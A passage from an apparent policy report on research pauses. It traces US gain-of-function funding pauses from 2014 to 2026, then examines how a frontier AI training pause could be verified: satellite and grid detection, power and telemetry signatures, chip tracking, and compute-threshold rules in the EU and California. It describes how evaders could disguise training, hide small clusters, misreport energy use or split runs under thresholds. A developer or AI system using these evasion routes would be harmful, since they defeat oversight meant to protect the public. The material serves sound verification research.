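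Ralph Baric, a coronavirus researcher in North Carolina, had been adapting SARS and MERS viruses to mice. The 2014 pause affected this work because mice are mammals, and Baric stopped when NIH asked. He objected in a WFDD radio report (2014) that mice do not sneeze, and that viruses adapted to mice are less able to infect human cells. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose bird flu experiments had helped to set off the 2012 pause, told NPR (2014) that he would halt H5N1 transmission studies the government had already approved. He was waiting for NIH to say whether the pause applied to some of his other projects.

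When the pause ended, NIH director Francis Collins said it had stopped funding for 21 projects, ten of which had eventually received money through exemptions while it was still in force, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. In November 2014, the only exceptions a NIAID official could name concerned public health, such as animal models of SARS and MERS for developing treatments, which were similar to Baric's work. A funder can make such exceptions without anyone's consent, whereas neither side in the nuclear moratorium could have exempted ten of its own tests and expected the moratorium to last.

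### The framework of December 2017

The pause lasted three years and two months, more than three times as long as planned. NIH lifted it on 19 December 2017, the day its parent department, Health and Human Services, released a framework for deciding which of these proposals to fund (NIH, 2017).

Under the framework, officials from across the department would review a proposal before NIH funded it if the research was likely to create, transfer or use an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen". NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) defines this as a pathogen that is likely to spread widely and uncontrollably among people, is likely to cause serious illness or death, and has had at least one of those properties strengthened. The framework was broader than the pause because it covered every pathogen, but narrower because the result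 had to be both contagious and virulent.

Applicants also had to show that no safer method could answer the same question equally well. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long opposed such experiments, saw a loophole. Some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become highly contagious, can be answered only by a dangerous experiment, so an applicant who asks one of them automatically meets the requirement. Lipsitch still called the framework "a small step forward" because it created a formal process, though Collins did not think it changed very much.

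Officials rarely used the framework. *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the department's preparedness office, lists only four projects reviewed under it. The reviewers approved two with changes and rejected the dangerous parts of the other two. Those parts were so central to one project that NIH funded none of it. Scientists may have proposed very little work of this kind, but officials may also have failed to refer some of it for review. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, warned that the phrase "reasonably anticipated" allowed "subjective and potentially inconsistent interpretations", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS' oversight of pathogen research is lacking, report finds*.

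### The suspension of May 2025

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed the executive order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the government had a new policy, due within 120 days. It ended funding outright for such research by foreign organisations in China and other "countries of concern", or wherever oversight was inadequate.

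The order's definition has two conditions. The research must seek or achieve one of seven outcomes, among them greater harm, resistance to medicines, a wider range of hosts and the revival of an extinct pathogen. It must also be capable of causing "significant societal consequences". The first condition is easy to meet. Read literally, it covers a laboratory that makes a drug-resistant strain of a bacterium to study resistance. How much research the order stopped therefore depended mainly on the second condition, for which the order contained no test.

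NIH allowed less flexibility than in 2014. Its *Implementation Update* (2025) of 18 June announced that NIH would suspend all support for research meeting the definition, including collaborations it supported without funding, and would consider no requests for exceptions. Grant holders had until 30 June to search their projects for anything NIH had missed.

### Forty awards or two hundred

NIAID staff drew up a list of projects that might meet the definition, then submitted a shorter list of those they judged did meet it. Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, ordered them to submit the full list for a temporary pause. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a post in which NIH called the staff's judgement inappropriate because the final decision on each project would depend on a policy that did not yet exist.

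Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted more than 40 suspended awards, at least 22 of them on tuberculosis. It also cited a letter in which Memoli flagged another 172 awards for possible suspension. If NIH had halted those too, the total would have passed 210. The group had an obvious interest in the dispute, but its count still looks fairly accurate. 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, put the number of paused projects at 40 in September 2026, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics find the choice of tuberculosis odd, because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it.

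A campaign group had to do the counting because outsiders cannot tell from NIH's searchable database of funded projects which ones officials consider risky. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that the health department tells other parts of the government how many projects involve certain higher-risk pathogens, but doesn't report the number more widely. A funding pause is therefore easy for the funder to detect but much harder for everyone else. If two governments agreed to stop paying for the same research, each would have to show the other its files or trust that the other had stopped.

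### The policy of July 2026

The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. It turns the suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research into a permanent ban on federal funding for it. A single independent body reviews research that might, but would not necessarily, produce one of the seven outcomes, to make sure it stays outside the ban.

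Much of the policy deals with checking what grant holders are doing. Researchers must state in writing whether their proposals meet the definitions, and an official at their institution must certify that the application is truthful. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers declare that a project raises no concern. Anyone whose experiment unexpectedly meets the definitions must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

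Grant agreements will also state that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording is tied to the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover triple damages from people who lie to obtain federal money. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share, so a technician who knows about a forbidden experiment will have a financial reason to reveal it. The funder already knows where every grant goes, but these added measures suggest that it can learn little from grant files about what happens in the lab.

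According to 虎嗅网's article, Lipsitch thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict in practice. The policy's wording supports that worry, because a footnote to its definition of banned research calls for weighing a project's potential medical benefits against its potential harms. Officials could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same experiment depending on how useful they think it is. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, expects the policy to discourage all research into infectious disease.

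The suspension continued after the policy appeared. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), flagged projects stay paused until the review body exists, which was due in mid-October, and agencies have issued detailed guidance, which was due in mid-November. In early December, ASPR was still promising details of the review body "at a later date", so the projects are probably still paused.

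### Research that others pay for

The 2025 order also asked for a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" dangerous research that receives no federal funding, and a proposal for any new laws needed. Both were due within 180 days. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* notes that the deadline for the strategy, 1 November 2025, has passed. The July 2026 policy says only, in a footnote, that a working group will explore the options and that stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute.

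Privately funded research is mostly outside federal rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) explains that no general federal law governs laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. The main exception is a programme that controls who may possess, use and transfer certain dangerous agents. In 2017 Lipsitch asked for the funding pause to cover private money, and by early 2023 GAO and the biosecurity board were among those recommending wider oversight, as the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* recounts.

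The government has some influence over work it doesn't pay for, because most universities want to keep their federal grants. An institution with any federal money for biology must now check all its biological research against the definitions and report the risky projects that others fund, but it doesn't have to stop them.

| Who pays | October 2014 | 2025 suspension | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
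| US government, new projects | No money without an exemption | NIH refuses applications | Ban, with review of borderline cases |
| US government, existing grants | Request to stop, and no further instalments | NIH suspends support, with no exceptions | Suspension continues until the review system exists |
| Others, at institutions with federal grants | Request to stop | Promise of a strategy | Institutions must report the work every year |
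| Others, at institutions without federal grants | Request to stop | Promise of a strategy | Encouragement to adopt similar oversight |

An institution in the last row may find it harder to get federal money later if it ignores the encouragement. That risk matters to a small, ambitious research institute but not to a company that never intends to apply.

The screening of synthetic DNA orders now has the same gap. A new federal policy covers only scientists with government grants, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else.

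### Projects and experiments

A funder pays for projects, but the danger lies in particular experiments, and one project may contain dozens. In May 2016 NIH (2016) told EcoHealth Alliance, a New York grant holder, that one aim of its coronavirus research appeared to fall under the pause. The letter named only that aim, which was to test predictions about how the viruses pass between species. According to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, the grant's managers and a review committee then decided that the pause did not apply. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against this kind of research, but the letter itself confirms that NIH was at first inclined to apply the pause.

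When the pause covered only part of a project, NIH could remove that part and keep funding the rest. In its 2014 notice, NIH suggested that officials and researchers could redirect a proposal to experiments outside the pause. This happened with two bird flu projects that had passed scientific review in 2013. ASPR records that after October 2014 the money stayed within the same awards and supported other research, so the payments alone would not have revealed the pause.

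Redirecting money is an honest way to comply with a pause, and it weakens the pause only if the substitute work leads to the same result, as it sometimes may. Because the 2014 rule did not cover isolated genes or computer models, a laboratory could study parts of a virus separately and leave the assembly for later. In December 2017 Kawaoka said that his team had been identifying changes that help the enzyme that copies bird flu viruses' genes work better in mammalian cells. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that the team now planned to propose the experiments that the pause had prevented, so some of the groundwork had apparently continued in the meantime.

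Similarly, the 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even when scientists use it to design new forms of biological agents, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the designed agent.

### Restarting the payments

An administration can end a funding pause without the agreement of a foreign government or an assembly of scientists. A later administration can also undo that decision. The Heritage Foundation wants Congress to write the 2025 order into law because any future president could revoke it.

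The research restarted well after the pause was lifted. The two bird flu projects went to the new review panel in 2018, and NIAID released the money in 2019, four to five years after the original halt. NIAID's support for one of them, on the transmissibility of bird flu in mammals, ended in August 2020.

The interrupted laboratories' losses are poorly documented. Mark Denison, a coronavirus researcher at Vanderbilt University, told the biosecurity board in 2014 that the pause affected few laboratories, but affected them significantly. A grant pays for people and animals as well as experiments. Frozen viruses can be stored for years if somebody keeps the freezer running, but a junior scientist whose salary stops will look for another job, and a laboratory cannot keep infected mice until a committee finishes its review. In 2014 NIH let some researchers redirect their money, so they could presumably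 keep much of their staff. Suspending the whole award, as in 2025, also stops the money for salaries.

Such a gap may harm tuberculosis research more than most, because the bacterium grows slowly and a single animal experiment can take many months. By December 2026 the suspension had lasted about a year and a half, nearly a third of a typical five-year grant. Once it ends, projects that go to the new review body may wait up to another 90 days for a recommendation.

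## Whether a frontier training run can be seen from outside

Companies pay for most large AI training runs themselves, so governments cannot find these runs in their own grant files. To check a pause, an inspector would have to find the data centre, learn whether its chips were training a model or serving customers, and work out how much computation the run had used. Satellite pictures and electricity records help mainly with finding the building. The other two tasks require much closer access, through meters on the power supply, taps on the network, logs from the chips or permission to repeat part of the work.

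### How long a run takes

An H100 chip can do about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, which is 40% of its rated speed. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 of these chips therefore takes

10^26 / (100,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

With fewer chips, the same run takes proportionally longer.

| H100 chips | Approximate power | Time for 10^26 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
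|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 29 days | 290 days |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | 290 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | 8 years | 79 years |

(The power figures allow one kilowatt per chip. Cooling can add more than half as much again.)

A nuclear test is over in an instant, so a seismic network can only detect it afterwards. A training run lasts weeks or months, and an inspector who finds it in time can stop it before the model is finished. But training runs are harder to detect from outside. Seismometers on other continents can record a nuclear explosion, and the country that set it off cannot prevent this. A training run gives off little except heat, and the same data centre also gives off a lot of heat when it runs models for customers.

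Nobody would start an eight-year run today, because a rival who started later with better chips and methods would finish first. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, applies a formula from Epoch AI for the longest run worth starting. A run of T years that has to finish by a given date uses the technology available when it starts. If chips, algorithms and budgets together improve at a continuous rate of g a year, the result is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T = 1/g. At recent rates of progress, 1/g is about four and a half months.

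A pause would make longer runs worthwhile, and longer runs need fewer chips. Parshall assumes that under a strict treaty, chips would improve by 6% a year and algorithms by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%, which makes the longest worthwhile run about 740 days. At the speed used in the table, 3,900 chips could complete 10^26 FLOP in that time while drawing only about 4 megawatts. Inspectors would have two years to catch the run, but the site would be much smaller. The arithmetic is correct, but the growth rates are guesses about a world with a treaty. They appear in a footnote, and Parshall says that AI wrote most of the paper's footnotes, without specifying which.

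### Finding the data centre

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI agreement into three problems. Inspectors have to stop monitored chips from doing forbidden work, keep new chips from reaching unmonitored sites, and find existing chips that nobody has declared. Koopmanschap and Barten consider the first two solvable even if dangerous runs become much smaller. In the worst case, inspectors could cut the power to a monitored site, and governments could halt chip production, which depends on a handful of companies. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Finding hidden chips becomes unmanageable first, yet the eight proposals the paper reviews pay more attention to monitoring known ones.

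A data centre turns its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment can reveal what the building is. A site with 10,000 H100s must remove about 10 megawatts of heat. The chips would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but they would need rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which normally serve much bigger buildings. Among American commercial buildings, 43% of those above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of the rest. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

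Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. This figure comes from a single test of image-recognition software, which detected every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The largest it missed was 3.2 megawatts, so the software's true limit could lie anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The hypothetical two-year run on 3,900 chips falls within that range. Intelligence agencies may also do better than public software.

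A large data centre does not necessarily contain AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. Many of these have nothing to do with AI. Smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw a lot of power around the clock.

Public sources can nevertheless reveal a good deal. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite pictures to locate sites holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It looked only for large sites that it could confirm publicly, so a more thorough search would find more. It could trace 15.7 million of the chips to the company that owned them, though not always to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the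 largest hidden cluster, but it is not very reassuring, because a million H100s in one place could complete a 10^26 run in three days.

The 10-megawatt estimate also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. A determined state could disguise a building or generate its own electricity. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they do not rule out hidden sites of that size, let alone ones with 10,000. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, is more optimistic about detecting large sites, because the power lines that feed them are visible even in public satellite images. Inspectors might still have to visit every aluminium smelter to check that it had not been secretly converted into a data centre.

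Electricity records may help to find smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s, with their cooling, draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Most businesses use far more power by day than at night. In one sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load as steady as a data centre's. Utilities already look for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s, at sites that Parshall estimates drew 20 to 40 kilowatts each. The provincial utility cut the theft by more than 80% by comparing the power leaving its substations with the total on its customers' meters.

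A small cluster is harder to spot if it shares a meter with a larger business, so inspectors would have to visit some businesses at random. Suppose a violator spread a 10^26 run over about 130 small clusters, and 235,000 American sites were large enough to hide one. Parshall finds that inspectors making fewer than 3,000 random visits a year would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster within two years. A 10^25 run would need only 13 clusters, so inspectors would need to make about 24,000 visits a year for the same chance. For comparison, American workplace safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year.

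These figures assume that inspectors find the violation every time they visit a site where there is one, and that they can trust the electricity data. Those assumptions are reasonable for a government checking companies on its own territory, but a government checking a rival would depend on data from the rival's own utilities.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for buildings. Inspectors would count the chips in declared data centres, install cameras to make sure that no one removes any, and track new ones from the factory. Chips might eventually report their own location by measuring how long they take to exchange messages with servers in known places. Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones, since companies have already sold millions without any such system.

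### Telling training from serving customers

During training, a data centre's power use usually rises and falls in a regular cycle, about once a second. In each step, thousands of chips draw high power while they calculate, then less while they exchange the resulting corrections to the weights. Power use also varies when the data centre answers customers' requests, but without a regular cycle, because the requests arrive at irregular times.

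*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests whether a meter on a data centre's main supply can detect this rhythm. The meter has to measure the power at least twice a second. Software then looks for a repeating cycle and tracks it as its speed changes, which happens in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. In simulations, the software recognised at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

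A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for continuous monitoring, because a day contains 288 five-minute periods and an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms a day. Kimpson and his colleagues therefore combined the evidence from many periods and set the threshold so that only about one innocent data centre in a thousand would ever trigger an alarm. They then simulated operators who tried to disguise the rhythm of training. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the software still detected 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. In a small experiment on a real chip, training with this disguise needed 93% more computation to reach the same result.

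The researchers simulated the data centres and had to devise their own model of customer traffic, without measurements to check it against. The software also detects a rhythm in power draw whatever its cause, and some ordinary work, such as running a model over a large batch of documents, has a similar rhythm. Operators may install equipment that evens out a data centre's power draw for the sake of the grid. This equipment could mask the rhythm, and inspectors would then have to move the meter closer to the chips.

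Measurements on individual chips are more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a newer relative of the H100, and recorded the current ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, their software distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models new to it. The clearest sign of training was the weight update at the end of each step, which never happens in inference. When they disguised training in four ways, the software detected three at least 99% of the time and the fourth between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule designed for the fourth raised its detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%.

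These methods require inspectors to learn in advance what forbidden work looks like. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tested a system, on one H200 chip, that learns what permitted work looks like. The inspector first records the chip doing the work its owner has declared, such as answering requests or sitting idle, and the system then flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, typically raised an alarm within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours. However, it depends on an accurate first recording. If the recording leaves out some permitted work, the system raises constant alarms, which alert the inspector to the mistake. If the owner secretly trains a model during the recording, the system may learn to accept training and later miss it without warning.

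Modern chips also measure their own power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine such readings, taken once a second, to identify training with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguised cases. The method needs no extra sensors, but the owner's software reports the readings and could falsify them. It would therefore work against a dishonest owner only if the chips were tamper-resistant.

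Inspectors could also examine the data that passes between chips. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe network taps, devices that copy this traffic so that a trusted computer can compare it with what the owner has declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway that would record all traffic entering and leaving a cluster for later checking. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting the traffic instead. A group of 128 chips, for instance, could have fast connections to one another but a very slow one to the outside. The slow connection could carry answers to customers, which are short pieces of text, but not the much larger updates that chips exchange during a big training run. An inspector would then only need to check that the slow connection was still in place.

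Reinforcement learning will probably be harder to recognise than the training in most of these tests, because much of it consists of running the model, just as serving customers does.

### Measuring the size of a run

If a pause allows small training runs and forbids large ones, inspectors also need to know the total number of operations in a run. The number of chips and how long they have run give an upper limit. But a large data centre that serves millions of customers could do far more computation than any training threshold allows, so inspectors also have to know how much of that computation was not training.

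Every operation uses energy, so an electricity meter might seem to settle the matter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that it does not. The energy an operation needs depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers, which numbers it is multiplying and the voltage it runs at. The owner controls all of these, and the meter reveals none of them. An owner can do the declared work efficiently, claim that it was inefficient, and spend the energy saved on undeclared work. The most that the owner can hide within the energy budget is

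hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in energy per declared operation + uncertainty in other energy use) / lowest energy per hidden operation

Kimpson and colleagues used measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, an older model, to calculate that in the worst case, inspectors using a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of a site's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format. They also worked out a way of running the chips that would hide work equal to at least 41% of declared capacity. If inspectors could repeat the declared work and observe the conditions in which the chips ran, the upper limit on hidden work could fall from 116% to 5.9%.

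At full rated speed, a data centre with 100,000 H100s could do 2.5 × 10^26 operations in 29 days. If the same percentages held there, hiding 41% of those operations would allow a frontier-scale run of 10^26 operations in a month. At 5.9%, the same run would take about seven months, even if every hidden operation went into it. A power meter is therefore much more useful when inspectors can also repeat some of the work.

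The idea of repeating work to check a training run comes largely from Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, named after an AI model from 2022. The procedure has several steps:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip copies the part of the model's weights that the chip is holding and computes a short code from the copy, called a hash. Even a slightly different set of weights would give a different hash.
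2. The developer keeps a record of the run, with the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, make sure that nobody has tampered with them, and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer produces the matching record, in a form that protects commercial secrets.
5. The two sides repeat parts of the training on a computer that both trust, and check that the recorded data and settings really lead to the recorded weights.
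6. The inspectors use the record to add up the computation and check any other rules, such as a ban on certain training data.

A developer who wanted to cheat would have to invent a false training history that led to exactly the same weights. Shavit thinks this would probably be very difficult but does not prove it.

Inspectors could detect a large training run by examining a random sample of chips. A run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP that took 30 days would occupy about 49,000 H100s even if they ran at full rated speed, or roughly one in 200 if the world had ten million such chips. By Shavit's formula, inspecting about 500 random chips a month would give a 90% chance of picking at least one that had stored evidence of the run. With 20 million chips, close to Epoch AI's count, inspectors would need to examine about 1,000 a month. Catching every run the size of Chinchilla, which used about 6 × 10^23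 FLOP, would take more than 100,000 inspections a month even with ten million chips. The smallest run that inspectors could detect therefore depends mostly on how many inspectors governments will pay for, unlike the detection limit of seismic monitors, which depends on background noise.

In this calculation, inspectors catch a run within 30 days after it ends, by which time the developer may have copied the weights many times. Shavit points out that they could catch it earlier by inspecting chips continuously and looking for runs that had reached only a fraction of the limit. That would take more inspections, but it would use the main advantage a training run offers inspectors over a nuclear explosion, which is that they can catch it before it finishes.

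### Which methods are ready

A pause on large training runs would regulate what data centres compute. The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues judges such rules unverifiable at present but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Observing another state without its cooperation is of limited use here, the report says, because it shows the outlines of a computing programme but not what the computers are doing. The report finds that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative technology, even under pessimistic assumptions, such as that developers will be able to spread large runs over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. But the agreements it considers verifiable today are mostly ones to share knowledge, transfer chips or pool resources.

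Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: chip security features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They reach a similar conclusion about the technology, expecting a determined state to be able to get around the first three layers until researchers solve a long list of problems. The studies from 2026 have made progress on the sensors, but mainly with single chips, individual servers or simulated data centres. A cluster of 100,000 chips running a mixture of work for a hostile owner would be a much harder test.

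The methods that rely on people could start sooner. A large run needs engineers, technicians and managers, and any of them might reveal it. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are. Intelligence agencies have missed large programmes before. In 1961, Western governments missed the Soviet Union's preparations to resume nuclear testing.

Scher and Thiergart also stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors who can walk through a data centre do not need a chip that reports its own location. In the simplest case, the owner switches the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off. This would give far more certainty than any analysis of power signals, but the site could no longer serve customers.

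### Progress that leaves no trace

Some critics object that inspectors are looking for the wrong thing, because much of the progress in AI comes from better algorithms. A researcher can think of one without using a data centre, and testing it may take only a few chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers it very likely that, under an agreement, inspectors would know of the large clusters, but warns that violators might have small secret ones. It suggests that inspectors review the code of monitored training runs for new methods. This would reveal an algorithm only once somebody used it on a monitored cluster.

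The objection is right about research, but a developer with a better algorithm still needs chips to train a large model. The number it needs keeps falling as algorithms improve. Suppose a dangerous model now takes 10,000 chips, about the smallest cluster that satellites reliably find. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the recent rate that Parshall uses, then after about two years a developer could train an equally capable model in the same time with 1,000 chips. If a pause slowed the improvement to 50% a year, the same reduction would take almost six years. Better chips would shorten both periods.

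*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that spreading training over many sites could also make frontier runs harder to detect physically within a decade. Governments that want to rely on satellites therefore have a limited time to do so, which they could use to register existing chips and start tracking new ones while most of the chips that matter are still in large buildings.

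## Whether AI development can be split into smaller or different work

A limit on the size of training runs works only if developers can't reach the same result through several smaller ones. Developers can split a training run because each part can start from the weights the previous part produced. By contrast, fifteen ten-kiloton nuclear tests would not show a designer how a bomb at the 1974 treaty's 150-kiloton limit behaves. The drafters of an AI pause therefore have to decide which pieces of work to count together, and also whether to restrict research that never produces a large model.

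### Where one run ends and another begins

During pre-training, developers regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and everything else they need to continue from that point. Large clusters break down so often that no long run is continuous. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that when Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, the training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, those 54 days of training come to about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If every restart began a new run, the average run would have been only about 7 × 10^22 FLOP. No regulator would count runs that way, but a developer who stops at a checkpoint, waits three months and continues with new data has a better argument that the second stretch is a separate run.

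The original plan doesn't settle the question either, because developers change plans midway. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion weights over the internet with many outside contributors. They lengthened the training schedule partway through because too few contributors took part. They finished by training the model on 14 billion fragments of higher-quality material, about 1.3% of the total, which improved its results on harder tests and slightly worsened them on some easier ones.

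Reinforcement learning starts from a pre-trained model and can greatly improve it. OpenAI's o-series, which began in 2024, were its first models trained to reason at length before answering, and they were much better than its earlier GPT-4o at mathematics and programming. In its breakdown of OpenAI's 2024 spending, Epoch AI assumed that the company built them on GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, using 1% to 30% of the computation that the original models had needed. It estimated that training GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the extra training may have taken as little as 10^23 FLOP or more than 10^25. These figures rest on assumptions, and later models may well have needed more. Even at the top of the range, OpenAI gained a new kind of ability without repeating the pre-training.

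Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, can take even less compute. Lidin and colleagues turned their model into a chatbot with about 15 billion fragments of conversations, code and other examples. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that took about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, a little over 1% of the compute they had used for pre-training. They report significant progress on tests of mathematics and instruction-following, where models usually do badly before fine-tuning.

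A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for this purpose (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). If the average answer was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) long and the model used 200 billion weights for each token, writing all the answers would have taken about 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP training run. Nobody outside MiniMax knows how much its models improved as a result, but distillation lets a company benefit from another developer's large run, including one completed before a pause.

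Extra computation at inference is the easiest kind to divide. If the same hypothetical model generated 100,000 fragments of reasoning before answering a question, it would use about 4 × 10^16 FLOP, or 100 seconds on one H100 at the speed used for training. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take 250 million such answers. The weights stay the same, so the benefit ends with the answer unless the developer saves good answers and trains on them. Companies already have plenty of capacity for inference. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between research and development and inference in 2025.

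All these methods work better from a strong starting model. A pause on pre-training would stop developers from making better starting models, but they could keep improving the ones they have, possibly for years.

### How European and Californian laws count

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 place extra duties on the developers of the largest models, but neither forbids a training run. To identify those models, the laws' drafters had to decide which computation to count toward each one.

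Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Its provider must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the large pre-training run as the start of a model, and everything the same company later does to improve it as part of the same model. If the company starts from existing weights, or merges the weights of several models, it must include the computation that produced them, so stopping at a checkpoint does not reset the total.

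The Commission also counts the computation a developer uses to generate private training data with an AI model. If the model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best ten, all 100 count. But the developer may leave out tests of the finished model, experiments that are useful only for what people learn from them, and the training of a parent model used for distillation. A company could therefore use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model and distil it into a smaller one whose official total is under 10^25. The Commission can still classify the smaller model as a systemic risk because of its abilities, but a pause based only on the count would not cover it.

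California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

| Computation | EU, 10^25 FLOP | California, 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
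| Later training by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Writing private training data | Counts, including discarded answers | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Training a parent model for distillation | Does not count | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Experiments that only teach researchers something | Does not count | Not mentioned in the definition |
| Changes by another company | That company takes on a provider's duties if it adds more than a third | The model's total rises, but the company must have used enough computation itself |

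Both laws have gaps in the case described in the last row. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes responsible for the result only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If ten companies in turn each add 30% to the compute of the model they receive, none of them exceeds that threshold, yet the final model has about 14 times as much training compute as the original. In California, if one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the result is a frontier model, but on a plain reading neither company is a "frontier developer", because neither has used 10^26 operations on it.

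These examples are contrived, the guidelines are not binding, and the Commission can look at the facts of each case. Companies also have little reason to take so much trouble to avoid paperwork, though they would have a much stronger reason if the alternative were to stop work.

A running total is also hard to apply to models that already exist when a pause begins. If the limit applied to a model's whole history, nobody could lawfully further train a model already above it, even to fix a safety fault. If the limit applied only to new computation, a developer could keep adding permitted amounts to the same model. A drafter could instead set an allowance for each existing model, measured from the day the pause began. Inspectors would then need a reliable record of which weights each new model came from.

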